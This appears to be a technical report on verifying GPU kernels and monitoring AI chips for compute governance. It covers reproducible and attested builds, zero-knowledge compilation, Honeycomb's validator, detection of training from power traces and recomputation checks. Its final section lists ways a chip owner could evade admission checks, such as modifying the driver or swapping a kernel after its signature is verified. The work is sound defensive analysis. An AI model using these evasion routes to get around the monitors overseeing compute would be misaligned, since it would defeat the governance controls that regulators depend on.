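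Alive2, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues presented in 2021, checks individual compilations instead of proving the whole compiler correct. It compares a program in LLVM's intermediate representation before and after an optimization and searches for an input that would make the optimized version behave incorrectly. It found 47 new bugs in LLVM. Triton and XLA both use LLVM, so Alive2 could in principle check part of their work. But it examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, and it does not cover Triton's earlier stages or the translation from PTX to machine code.

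The more recent *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes VOLTA, a tool that can prove that two GPU kernels perform the same computation. It handles matrix multiplications, convolutions and several kinds of attention, including kernels that a compiler or a language model has optimized. An approver could use such a tool to compare an autotuned kernel with a simple version that a person had reviewed. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences between correct kernels.

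A complete check of this kind would remove the need to trust the compiler. The approver would sign the StableHLO, and the admission check would accept any cubin with a proof that it performs the same computation, even if the owner's software had produced it. No published tool appears to prove this kind of match between StableHLO or Tile IR and NVIDIA's machine code. NVIDIA does not publish a full specification of that machine code, so an outside group building such a tool would first have to work out what each instruction does.

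## Proving that a binary came from approved source

No tool can yet prove that a cubin performs the same computation as its StableHLO program, so an approver could ask for the cubin's provenance, which is evidence of its source code, tools and build process. With good provenance, an approver can review readable source code and still control which machine code runs.

Reviewing source code achieves little without proof that the binary was built from it. In 2020, attackers who had broken into a build server at the software company SolarWinds swapped a source file during compilation, and customers received an update with a backdoor. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attestable Builds* that the company's source repository never changed, so only an inspection of the build machines revealed the attack. Similarly, the owner of a governed chip could submit harmless source for approval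 and then try to load a cubin compiled from different code.

There are three main ways to prove that a binary came from approved source. Independent parties can repeat the build and compare the results, a TEE can run the compiler and sign a statement of what it did, or a proof system can run the compiler and produce a mathematical proof. No published proposal appears to apply any of them to kernels on governed AI chips.

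### Rebuilding and comparing the bytes

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always yield an identical file. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare hashes. If someone tampers with one build machine, its output will not match that of other machines.

Checking a binary by recompiling its source needs no special hardware, and a government that trusts nobody else can do it itself. Three organisations in different countries could also each compile a kernel's source and sign the cubin's hash if their own copy matched. The chip could require two of the three signatures, so someone trying to cheat would have to corrupt two organisations.

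Most packages in some large software collections are already reproducible. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reports that, as of November 2023, 95.2% of packages in the current release of Debian, a version of Linux, were reproducible, compared with 75.8% for Arch Linux. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from old snapshots of the Nix software collection. Between 69% and 91% came out identical, depending on the snapshot, and the rate generally rose over time.

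Builds usually fail to reproduce for mundane reasons. A compiler may write the date or the name of the build folder into its output, or a packaging tool may list files in whatever order the disk returns them. Build dates caused about 15% of the failures that Malka and colleagues found. An unreproducible component also affects every program that includes it. Hugenroth and colleagues note that Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image.

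Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had all been reproducible in the past. Only 15,831 (83.7%) could still be built, and the rest failed partly because the tools and services they relied on had changed. By contrast, more than 99% of the Nix packages still compiled. Nix records each package's dependencies and tools precisely. To recheck a kernel years later, an approver would need to keep similar records and copies of the tools themselves.

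### Making a kernel reproducible

To rebuild a kernel exactly, someone has to know every input that can affect the machine code. The main ones are:

| Input | How it can change the kernel | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | A new version may generate different instructions | Record a hash of every tool, including ptxas |
| Target GPU | With `-arch=native`, nvcc compiles for whatever GPUs it finds in the machine | Name the GPU explicitly |
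| Options | `--use_fast_math` selects faster, less exact division and square roots | Record the full list of options |
| Environment | Environment variables can affect Triton, and folder names may end up in the output | Build in a fixed container |
| Specialization | Triton compiles separate versions for different data types, constants and alignments | Record these facts for each version |
| Autotuning | Small timing differences can change which candidate wins | Save the winning settings |

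Triton's cache key already includes much of this list, so a developer could adapt that information for a build record. Autotuning needs more care because it can select different kernels on identical machines.

Linux developers solved a similar problem. Linux can arrange some of its internal data structures in a random order to make attacks harder, which would normally make every build different. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* tells developers to generate the random seed beforehand, so that each build uses the same value. An autotuning result can likewise be generated beforehand and supplied as an input to each build.

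XLA has most of the necessary features. It can write all of a program's tuning results to one readable text file, and OpenXLA describes how to store such a file in a code repository for use in later tests. A rebuilder could load the file and set `--xla_fail_on_autotune_cache_miss`, which makes XLA stop with an error if a result is missing instead of timing new candidates. XLA can also compile for a GPU that is not present, so the rebuilder might not need that GPU.

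The rebuilder would not have to trust the developer's timings either. If the developer recorded a slow candidate as the winner, XLA would still generate that kernel from the approved source. A dishonest developer could do more damage by choosing a candidate that a compiler bug had made faulty.

A simpler option is to turn autotuning off with `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0`, which makes XLA pick the first valid settings every time. The resulting kernel may be slower than one compiled with saved autotuning results.

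TorchInductor has the same problem. The PyTorch developer drisspg (2025) traced differences in an attention example's gradients between runs to autotuning of a kernel that adds up many numbers. After a bug fix and a setting that forced TorchInductor to choose the same configuration each time, the numerical results had identical checksums across repeated runs, though this does not show directly that the cubins were identical.

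Rebuilders need to compare the cubins themselves, because comparing their results can't show whether the machine code is identical. OpenXLA warns that even an unchanged binary can give slightly different answers on each run, because its threads may add numbers in a different order.

### An untested assumption about GPU compilers

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of whether Triton, ptxas and XLA produce identical bytes when a developer fixes all these inputs. NVIDIA states that compiling Tile IR is deterministic for a fixed toolchain, configuration and GPU, but limits this to "a single tile-block thread" and gives no test results. The statement also does not cover the more common route through PTX.

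There is little public evidence, and it is mixed. In the forum post *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a user compiled the same few lines of code repeatedly with nvcc from CUDA 12.6 and got a file with a different hash each time. The code used an anonymous namespace, a C++ feature that keeps names private to one file, and nvcc had put a changing number into a variable's name. Without the namespace, the files were identical. The example shows that NVIDIA's tools can introduce such differences, but not whether a cubin would have changed, because the code contained no kernel.

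A proper test of whether compilation is reproducible would not be difficult. Someone could compile a few thousand kernels on several machines with every input fixed and compare the hashes. If some kernels' hashes still differed, no one could verify those kernels by rebuilding them until NVIDIA or the compiler's developers fixed the cause.

### Compiling inside a trusted execution environment

An attested build avoids this difficulty because it needs only one compilation, so the compiler's output doesn't have to be the same every time. The compiler runs inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a report that links the source to the resulting binary.

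Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines. One of the programs they tested was Clang, a large C and C++ compiler. The build goes through these steps:

1. A change to the source code triggers a build request. Control software on an ordinary, untrusted server starts a new enclave from a published image, a file that contains the operating system and build tools.
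2. The hardware records measurements of the image, which are hashes of everything in it.
3. A small program in the enclave, called the Enclave Client, starts a sandbox to contain the build.
4. The sandbox downloads Clang's source code and build instructions, hashes them and passes the hash to the Enclave Client. The client accepts this hash only once, before the build begins.
5. The build instructions run inside the sandbox and produce the Clang binary.
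6. The sandbox hashes the binary and passes that hash to the client too.
7. The client asks the hardware to sign a report containing the image's measurements, the source hash and the binary's hash.
8. The developer publishes the binary with the report, and the control software adds the report to a public log.

Someone who downloads Clang can then check the signature, confirm that the measurements match the published image, and compare the hashes with the source code and the file they received. This takes almost no time and requires no compiling.

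The sandbox is necessary because build instructions can run almost any command. Without the sandbox, the instructions could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a harmless program. They can still report a false hash for the binary, but this would not help an attacker because the hash would not match the file the user downloads.

Hugenroth and colleagues found that the enclave took about 42 seconds to start on average. Building all 11 test programs took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, which is 14% longer. With a more secure sandbox, the total was 2 hours 14 minutes, or 62% longer than on the ordinary server. Clang alone took 54 minutes on the ordinary server, 63 in the enclave and 79 with the more secure sandbox.

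The test programs included five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, and the enclave built them without changes to their source. Projects that already used GitHub's automated build service typically had to change fewer than ten lines in their configuration files.

### What Kettle adds

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a similar open-source system from Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the method. Kettle uses confidential virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors and keeps a more detailed record of the inputs, including the exact version and hash of every dependency and the hashes of the compilers.

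Kettle combines these input hashes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until a single hash remains. Changing any input changes this final hash. The structure, called a Merkle tree, also lets a developer prove that a build included a particular library without revealing the other inputs.

After the build, Kettle writes the inputs, the final hash and the hashes of all output files into a provenance document. The processor's attestation report has a 64-byte field for data from the virtual machine. Kettle puts the document's SHA-256 hash in the first 32 bytes and fills the other 32 with a random number from the person who requested the build. The processor then signs the whole report.

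The signing key stays inside the processor's security hardware, where neither the build instructions nor the server's administrator can use it to sign a false document. A kernel could therefore be signed at run time without exposing the key to the chip's owner, as long as the owner cannot physically break into the processor.

Kettle can also keep source code secret from the company that runs the server. The developer requests an attestation report from the virtual machine and uses it to confirm that the machine is running a genuine copy of Kettle. The developer sends the source only after this check, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. An AI company could use this process to compile its private kernels on someone else's hardware.

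Arko and Asad give no timings for Kettle. It does not yet have an inner sandbox like the one in Hugenroth and colleagues' prototype, so a malicious build script might be able to interfere with the software that records its inputs. On a governed chip, the check may be meant to constrain the same person who supplies the code, so a sandbox would be essential.

### Why the first build image must be reproducible

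An attestation report identifies the build image only by its measurements. The verifier still has to know that those measurements belong to a trustworthy image with a genuine compiler. A talk at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, made the more general point that without reproducible builds, attestation lets users check that software is authentic but doesn't let them tell what code is running.

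The publisher of the image could announce the correct measurements, but then everyone would have to trust the publisher. An attested build could produce the image, but its report would contain the measurements of an earlier image, and those would need checking too. The chain of images has to end with one that people can check another way.

If the first image is reproducible, anyone can check it by rebuilding it from public source and calculating the measurements that the hardware should report. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend starting from as little existing code as possible, but left this step for future work. Arko and Asad say that Kettle's image is already reproducible.

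For GPU kernels, the image would probably have to include the closed-source ptxas. A verifier could confirm that the image contained NVIDIA's official copy, but the approver would still have to trust ptxas to translate correctly.

### Attested builds for kernels compiled at run time

An approver could publish a list of acceptable build images and a list of acceptable source hashes. A customer's machine would compile a kernel inside a TEE while the job was running and attach the TEE's signed report to the cubin. The admission check would verify the report's signature, check that the build image and source hash were on the lists, and confirm that the cubin's hash matched the one in the report.

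This would suit autotuning well. A single attested build could produce all 154 candidates for the transformer block in HDCharles's log, and one provenance document could list all their hashes. The chip could then time every candidate, and two customers' machines could safely choose different ones. With `torch.compile`, however, editing a layer would still require a new entry on the approver's list of sources.

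A 42-second start-up time adds little to an hour-long Clang build, but it is a larger share of the total for most kernels, which compile far more quickly. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest starting some enclaves in advance so that they are ready to receive source code. Their system destroys each enclave after one build so that nothing carries over to the next, so a busy job would need a steady supply of new ones.

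Attested and reproducible builds also work well together. Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the same reproducible build in TEEs from several manufacturers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If all the binaries match, a verifier needs to trust only one manufacturer and does not have to decide which. This could help governments that distrust different chip makers accept the same kernel.

Reproducibility also helps if someone finds a security flaw in a TEE. The approver may then have to reject reports from the affected hardware and have the kernels rebuilt. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that a reproducible build would yield the same binary, so only the report would need replacing. If the build were not reproducible, the operator would have to install a new binary on every machine.

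### Proving a compilation mathematically

Both kinds of build require trust in either the people who repeat the build or the maker of the TEE. Zero-knowledge compilation replaces that trust with a mathematical proof. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) ran a C compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which executes a program and produces a proof that it did so correctly.

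The developer and the verifier first agree on a hash of the compiler. The developer then runs that compiler in the virtual machine, which records every instruction, register and memory access. It converts this record into a large system of polynomial equations that has a solution only if each step followed the rules. It then uses the equations to produce a relatively short proof, which it packages with a hash of the source and the compiled output.

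Even a developer with full control of the computer could not produce a valid proof for a compilation that never took place, assuming that the cryptography is sound and the virtual machine has no serious bugs. Ron and Monperrus tried changing the compiler, the source and the output, and reusing an old proof with a different file. The verifier rejected every attempt.

The method was tested on 200 randomly generated programs and on individual files from two cryptography libraries, OpenSSL and libsodium. The table gives the median for each group.

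| Programs | Normal compilation | Compilation with proof | Verification | Proof and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random programs | 0.0092 seconds | 78.9 seconds | 49.9 seconds | 2.8 MB |
| 31 OpenSSL files | 0.0021 seconds | 80.6 seconds | 48.6 seconds | 0.5 MB |
| 21 libsodium files | 0.0023 seconds | 82.3 seconds | 48.8 seconds | 0.5 MB |

For the typical random program, compiling with a proof took about 8,600 times as long as compiling normally. Verifying the proof took more than 5,000 times as long as normal compilation, so a verifier with the source and the compiler could have recompiled the program much faster. A proof would still be useful if the source were secret.

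Verification time hardly increases with the size of the program, so checking a proof would be quicker than repeating a long enough compilation. But producing the proof for the slowest random program took 979 seconds, at least 14,700 times its normal compilation time. At that rate, a proof for a compilation that normally takes one minute would take about ten days to produce.

The compiler in the experiment, ChibiCC, is also far simpler than Triton's toolchain. It is an educational project of about 10,000 lines, and Ron and Monperrus chose library files that avoided C features ChibiCC does not support. It produces assembly code for ordinary processors, which tools outside the proof must turn into a binary. A proof for a Triton kernel would have to cover Triton's Python code, MLIR, LLVM and ptxas. The virtual machine runs only programs built for the RISC-V processor design, so NVIDIA would also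 have to supply a RISC-V version of ptxas.

Ron and Monperrus expect proof systems to keep getting faster. Imamura considers them impractical for whole software builds today and uses TEEs instead. A sensible first step for GPUs might be to prove only one small stage of compilation and use an attested build for the rest.

### When the approved source is itself harmful

None of these methods can show whether the source code is acceptable. Arko and Asad write, "Attestation proves identity, not intent." If a repository contains a backdoor, an attested build compiles it and still produces a valid report.

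Provenance can still make harmful code harder to hide. In an attack discovered in 2024, someone added a malicious file to the release package of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, but left it out of the public repository. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that an attested build would have forced the attacker to put the file in the repository, where other developers could see it. Someone would still have had to notice that it was malicious.

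Imamura proposes pairing an attested build with an attestable audit, in which a TEE runs checking tools on the source code and signs a report of the results. These tools could include security scanners, automated tests, AI code reviewers or formal proof checkers. The audit report contains the same source hash as the build report, so a verifier can link the audit's findings to the binary without seeing the source.

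An approver could use this to check a company's secret kernels. For example, the audit might confirm that a kernel's source includes code to count its operations, and the build report would show that the cubin came from that source. The prototype only checks the syntax of a Python script and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes.

A developer could also run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that the verifier specify in advance which audits it requires. For AI chips, the approver would first have to define what the audit should look for, because a security scanner would not reveal that a kernel was meant for a prohibited training run.

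## Checking what a kernel does instead of who made it

Signing and provenance both require an approver to examine a kernel, a compiler or source code in advance. When software keeps generating new kernels, the approver could instead set rules for what kernels may do. The chip could check each kernel against those rules as it loads, or a monitor could check what the kernel did after it ran. Users could then compile any kernel with any compiler, and none of the 154 candidates in HDCharles's log would need a signature.

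### Proof-carrying code

The computer scientist George Necula set out an early version of this idea in a 1997 paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*. A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may write only to certain parts of memory. A stranger who sends the computer a program includes a formal proof that the program follows the policy. Before the program runs, a small checker derives the conditions for safety from the code and confirms that the proof establishes them.

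The stranger has to find the proof, which can be hard, while the owner only has to check it, which is mechanical. The owner has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the stranger or the compiler. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will usually no longer match it, and the checker will reject it. If the proof still matches, the altered program is safe too. A signature check would reject the altered program in both cases.

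### How Honeycomb checks a binary

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied a related idea to GPUs, to let programs whose owners do not trust one another share a GPU safely. When a program loads a kernel, a validator reads the machine code and tries to show that no execution can reach memory outside the permitted regions. Unlike Necula's checker, which receives a finished proof, the validator does most of the reasoning itself.

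One example kernel fills a region of memory with a single value. It uses 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte number. The validator works out a formula for the address from the machine code:

```
address = start + 4 × (256 × block + thread)
```

The block number is at most 127 and the thread number at most 255, so the last write begins 131,068 bytes after the start address. The program supplies that address at launch, so the validator doesn't have it when it checks the kernel. The developer therefore adds a precondition that the start address is at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the program's private memory. The validator can then show, without running the kernel, that all 32,768 threads stay within bounds. Honeycomb compares the preconditions with the actual inputs at every launch.

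The validator also rejects kernels that read a register before writing to it, or that jump to an address they calculate while running. Honeycomb keeps the code in memory that the kernel can't write to, so the kernel can't change itself after the validator accepts it.

The validator cannot check some irregular memory accesses. For example, a kernel may read a number from one array and use it as a position in another, but the validator does not track what the first array contains. The developer must then add a check that runs inside the kernel.

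The validator accepts only what it can prove, so it rejects some harmless kernels. In one case, the compiler turned the expression −1 − x into a single instruction that flips every bit of x. The validator could not interpret this instruction, so Mai and colleagues had to rewrite the source. A chip with such a validator might reject a kernel because of how the compiler optimized it. An autotuner could discard that candidate and try another, but a job with only one version of the kernel would stop.

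### Honeycomb's speed, hardware and trusted parts

The prototype supports one GPU, AMD's RX 6900 XT, a consumer card with 16 GB of memory. Mai and colleagues tested 23 programs, including image recognition, the language model BERT and the training of a small GPT model. Running times ranged from 11% shorter than normal to 27% longer. Some programs ran faster because Honeycomb uses a simpler driver. BERT took 2% longer, and GPT training did not slow down.

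Validation was quick. The slowest of 149 kernels took about 30 milliseconds, and all the kernels in the GPT program together took 162 milliseconds. Validation runs once, when the program loads, but a job that kept generating kernels would have to run it for each new one.

Honeycomb also made launches slower, because it inspects every request. An empty kernel took 25.06 microseconds to launch instead of 13.15. The added delay matters most for programs that run many short kernels.

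BERT and the image-recognition model needed no extra checks inside their kernels, but the GPT program needed 44, in kernels such as those that sort data. Developers had to supply preconditions, about 30 for each matrix multiplication kernel, but Mai and colleagues wrote a script to generate them. Some of the kernels came from PyTorch's own code generation, so the method also works on automatically generated kernels.

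Honeycomb does not trust the compiler, the operating system or the GPU driver. Two small monitoring programs control what reaches the GPU. One runs beside the application in a TEE on the CPU and allows only validated kernels to launch. The other supervises the driver. The trusted software has about 83,000 lines of code, including about 12,000 in the validator. The parts of Linux and its GPU driver that Honeycomb would otherwise have to trust have about 1.5 million lines.

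Users still have to trust the CPU's TEE, the GPU and its signed firmware. Mai and colleagues assume that an attacker can't read or alter the GPU's own memory. They also had not yet enabled the TEE for the monitor that supervises the driver.

### Research since Honeycomb

No published system appears to extend Honeycomb's validator to data-centre AI chips. A version for NVIDIA would have to interpret machine code that NVIDIA does not fully document. Several later tools analyse source code instead, so they would also need a trusted compiler or an attested build to show that their findings apply to the cubin.

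*GPUArmor* (2025) proposes a compiler that inserts memory checks into CUDA programs, along with new GPU instructions to support them. The checks happen while the kernel runs, so they can handle addresses that nobody could predict beforehand, but existing chips lack the new instructions.

*KernelArmor* (2026) is closer to Necula's scheme. An AI agent annotates a CUDA kernel with statements about which memory each thread may use. The tool VerCors then tries to prove that the kernel stays within its memory and that its threads do not interfere with each other. Nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning, but the proof depends on stated preconditions and on the tool's model of CUDA. VerCors also relies on the theorem prover Z3. Mai and colleagues had avoided such provers because Z3 alone has about 525,000 lines of code and occasionally makes mistakes.

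*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond memory safety and compares what two kernels compute. Its system first disturbs the timing of a kernel's threads to expose errors that depend on execution order. An AI agent then rewrites the candidate and a reference kernel in simpler forms that produce identical output in every test. Finally, a proof tool shows that the simpler forms perform the same calculation. Only testing links each original to its simpler form, so the result is strong evidence rather than a complete proof. The system worked on matrix multiplications in three GPU programming systems, including Triton, and found four previously unreported problems in very large kernels.

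### Memory safety does not limit use

Memory safety stops a kernel from reading another customer's data or overwriting a monitor's records. It does not limit what the chip's owner uses the kernel for. Honeycomb accepted a program that trains a language model because the program's kernels stayed within their own memory, and it would also accept the program if the training were prohibited.

Even a proof of exactly what a kernel computes would not show whether a job obeys a limit on training, because the same kernel can serve many purposes. That depends on the whole job, including which kernels ran, how often, on what data, and on how many chips. Load-time validation could still help enforce such a limit. For example, if a counter of operations were kept in protected memory, the validator could ensure that no kernel altered it.

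Petrie and Aarne consider how a guarantee processor, which sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, could check rules about whole jobs. It could scan ordinary workloads for suspicious patterns, compare the work with what the developer declared, or let developers use the chip only through a restricted framework. They also discuss keeping logs and occasional memory snapshots for human auditors. Petrie and colleagues list accurately logging and verifying a chip's operations as remaining work.

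### Scanning ordinary workloads

Scanning burdens developers the least. The guarantee processor would measure signals such as power use, memory use and traffic between chips, then estimate what kind of job was running. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a local language model could also read the kernel logs, so that no details would leave the building.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of an NVIDIA H200's power use. From these traces alone, their classifier distinguished training, inference (using a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The step that updates a model's weights made training especially easy to recognise.

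A classifier of this kind can still mistake permitted work for training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five loads that did no training but had a similar rhythm of power use. One was inference in which demand rose and fell about once a second. All three detection methods labelled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of traces.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, using a detector that learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the test used one GPU and a small model, and the detector depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340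 that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely.

Clearing a false alarm could require a developer to reveal a secret workload. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small, harmless program that triggers the same alarm. This would show that the alarm can be wrong, but not that it was wrong in the original case.

### Declaring the computation

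With a declared compute graph, the developer lists the operations in a job and the data each one uses. An entry might describe multiplying two particular matrices and storing the result in a certain place. It doesn't have to include the tile size or the number of warps, so every correct candidate from an autotuner would match it.

In a static declaration, the developer provides the whole graph before the job starts, and the guarantee processor can refuse a job that would break a rule. In a dynamic declaration, the host reports each operation as it happens, and the processor checks the growing record at intervals.

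A static declaration does not suit every model. Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a small network sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many specialised sub-networks. This selection happens while the model runs, so a fixed graph can't list the exact operations in advance. A dynamic declaration records which sub-networks the model used.

Checking programs in advance also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. No checker could therefore determine, for every program, whether it would carry out a prohibited calculation.

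A dynamic record avoids part of this problem because the processor only has to examine what the program did, not everything it might do. But prohibited work may have begun before the processor finds it, and someone has to define what prohibited training looks like in a list of operations. A checker that works in advance can instead get around the theorem by rejecting any program it can't decide about, as Honeycomb does. Petrie and Aarne think it's unclear how much the theorem matters for the fairly regular programs that run on AI chips.

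A limit on the total computation behind a model is easier to define. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor keeps a running count of the operations that contributed to its chip's data. When another chip sends data, the processor adds that chip's count to its own. A developer might try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as ordinary training data, so the system would also have to log incoming data and either have an auditor confirm where it came from or delay its use.

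### The size of the log

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip might run 10 kernels a second and that each kernel would take 1 KB to describe. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then produce 1 GB of records a second. A million chips would produce 10 GB a second, too much for one device to store.

Measured launch rates are far higher. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) counted the kernels that several language models launched on an H100. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed another model, also on an H100. The table converts their results into rates and applies the same 1 KB per kernel.

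| Work on one chip | Kernels | Time | Kernels per second | Log for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's estimate | – | – | 10 | 1 GB/s |
| Llama-3.2-1B reads 8,192 tokens | About 850 | 586 ms | 1,450 | 145 GB/s |
| Qwen-2.5-7B writes one token | About 280 | 14.83 ms | 19,000 | 1.9 TB/s |
| Llama-3.2-1B reads 512 tokens | 850 | 22 ms | 39,000 | 3.9 TB/s |
| OLMoE-1B/7B, a mixture of experts, reads 512 tokens | 13,741 | 260.5 ms | 53,000 | 5.3 TB/s |

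The count for the 8,192-token prompt assumes that the model launches about as many kernels for a long prompt as for a short one, as Vellaisamy and colleagues found for models of this type.

These are small models answering one request at a time, mostly with short kernels. Large training jobs give each kernel more work, so they probably run fewer kernels per second, but no published study appears to report the rate. To match the estimate of 10 kernels a second, the average kernel would have to run for about a tenth of a second. The estimate therefore looks too low, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more.

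The log could be much smaller than the table suggests, because the same kernels run repeatedly. In one test, OLMoE made 93,053 kernel launches with 222 different kernel names. The guarantee processor could store each description once, then record a short reference to it and the locations of the data for each launch. If each record took 32 bytes, 100,000 chips launching kernels at OLMoE's rate would produce about 170 GB of log data a second instead of 5.3 TB.

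Programs can also use CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command. The log could then contain one entry per replay. Chen found that CUDA Graphs also made the Qwen model about 26% faster on an H100. But they generally need fixed array sizes and a fixed order of operations, so they are harder to use with a mixture of experts, which launches the most kernels.

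Petrie and Aarne propose dividing the analysis among the guarantee processors and keeping summaries where possible. A count of operations, for example, takes up almost no space, no matter how many kernels contribute to it.

### Recomputing random results

A declaration is useful only if it is true. The guarantee processor can compare the declaration with the kernels themselves if it can see every kernel that reaches the chip and the chip can be relied on to execute them faithfully. If either condition fails, Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor recompute a random part of each result.

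Checking a kernel's output can take little computation. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices produces about 16.8 million numbers. Recomputing 500 of them, chosen at random, takes 0.003% of the original work. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99%.

A correct result shows that the chip did the declared work, but not that it did nothing else, so the verifier also has to account for the rest of the chip's time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) suggests sending the GPU random matrix multiplications and other tasks with a time limit. A GPU that is secretly busy should take longer to answer. The paper describes the response times as indications of use, not proof.

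Recomputation is also difficult because two correct kernels can give different answers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. An autotuner's choice of tile size can likewise change a kernel's result by changing the order of additions.

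Results also depend on the hardware. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a calculation that produces 0 on an NVIDIA L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. The verifier could accept answers within a set margin of error, but a dishonest operator could then hide small changes within that margin.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that exact comparison is often possible. Language models gave identical results on repeated runs when the GPU model, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions used atomic additions, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

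The verifier does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU. For one attention block, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers. Checking 3,200 randomly chosen text sequences would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand.

To imitate a kernel, however, the verifier has to know the order in which the kernel adds numbers. Cankaya worked this out for kernels from standard libraries. With `torch.compile`, the operator would have to save each generated kernel, or enough information to recreate it, but researchers could still compile whatever they liked without prior approval.

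Cankaya tested only inference. Training often uses atomic additions when calculating gradients, so exact recomputation may fail there. Developers can use kernels that add in a fixed order instead, and some already do for large training runs to make the runs easier to reproduce.

### A restricted framework

Petrie and Aarne's last option would let developers use the chip only through approved software with a limited set of functions. This software could leave out loops whose length depends on the data, or require developers to state a model's size before training it. These limits would make jobs easier to check and avoid many false alarms, because developers could not write some kinds of prohibited job.

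The framework could still compile and autotune its own kernels at run time. But the chip would have to reject kernels from any other source, so the admission check would again depend on who made the kernel. In practice, this is close to signing a kernel generator such as TorchInductor and accepting whatever it produces. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting PyTorch, but warn that its developers did not design it to be secure against its users, so it may contain weaknesses that let users escape the restrictions.

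## Whether these methods hold when the chip's owner is the one being checked

Most code signing protects a machine's owner. When a company signs its own Triton kernels, it chooses the key, installs the check and benefits if the check catches an altered file. A governance scheme would use the same check to stop the owner from running certain code. The owner controls the host, the driver and the compiler settings, often holds the keys, and can physically open the server.

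Confidential computing comes closer to this situation because it treats a machine's operator as a possible attacker. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model in which the attacker may control the host's operating system and have physical access to the server. But this attacker wants to read or alter a cloud customer's code and data, and the customer may run anything. An AI company that owns its chips is both operator and customer, so nobody running software in the protected virtual machine has a reason to resist the owner.

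The attackers may also be far more capable than ordinary intruders. O'Gara and colleagues write that governance mechanisms will need to withstand physical and non-physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states.

### Five places for the admission check

| Place | How an owner could get around it | Sees the final machine code? | Room for a compiler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python cache plug-in | Leave it out | Not always | Yes |
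| GPU driver | Modify the driver | Yes, but before it reaches the GPU | Yes |
| TEE on the host | Run the job outside the TEE, or attack the host physically | Yes, if the driver is inside the TEE | Yes |
| GPU firmware | Exploit a flaw or attack the chip physically | Yes, if NVIDIA routes kernels through the check | Very little |
| Guarantee processor | Disconnect it or break into its enclosure | Yes, if it can read every kernel | Very little |

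A plug-in such as Triton Cache Extensions is the easiest to bypass, because a program can load kernels without using Triton's cache. The driver is a better place to check signatures, since kernels normally pass through it. But NVIDIA publishes the source code of only one part of its driver, and the closed part that launches kernels runs in ordinary host memory, which the owner can edit.

A check on the host also happens too early. Suppose an approver has signed the PTX for the vector addition. The host confirms the signature, and the driver then compiles the PTX into machine code that the approver never saw. Or the owner could wait for the check to finish and then change the addition to a multiplication in memory. Either way, the host records a valid signature, but the GPU cannot check whether the instructions it receives match the signed file.

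Putting both the check and the driver in a TEE would prevent this substitution if the GPU also rejected kernels from any other source, which today's GPUs do not do. In confidential mode, the driver encrypts what it sends to the GPU, so the owner could not alter a kernel on the way without breaking the TEE. However, Gu and colleagues note that anyone with host access can change the confidential-mode settings. When the mode is on, the customer's software checks the GPU's attestation report, but for governance the GPU would need to check the host's report and refuse to work with unapproved software.

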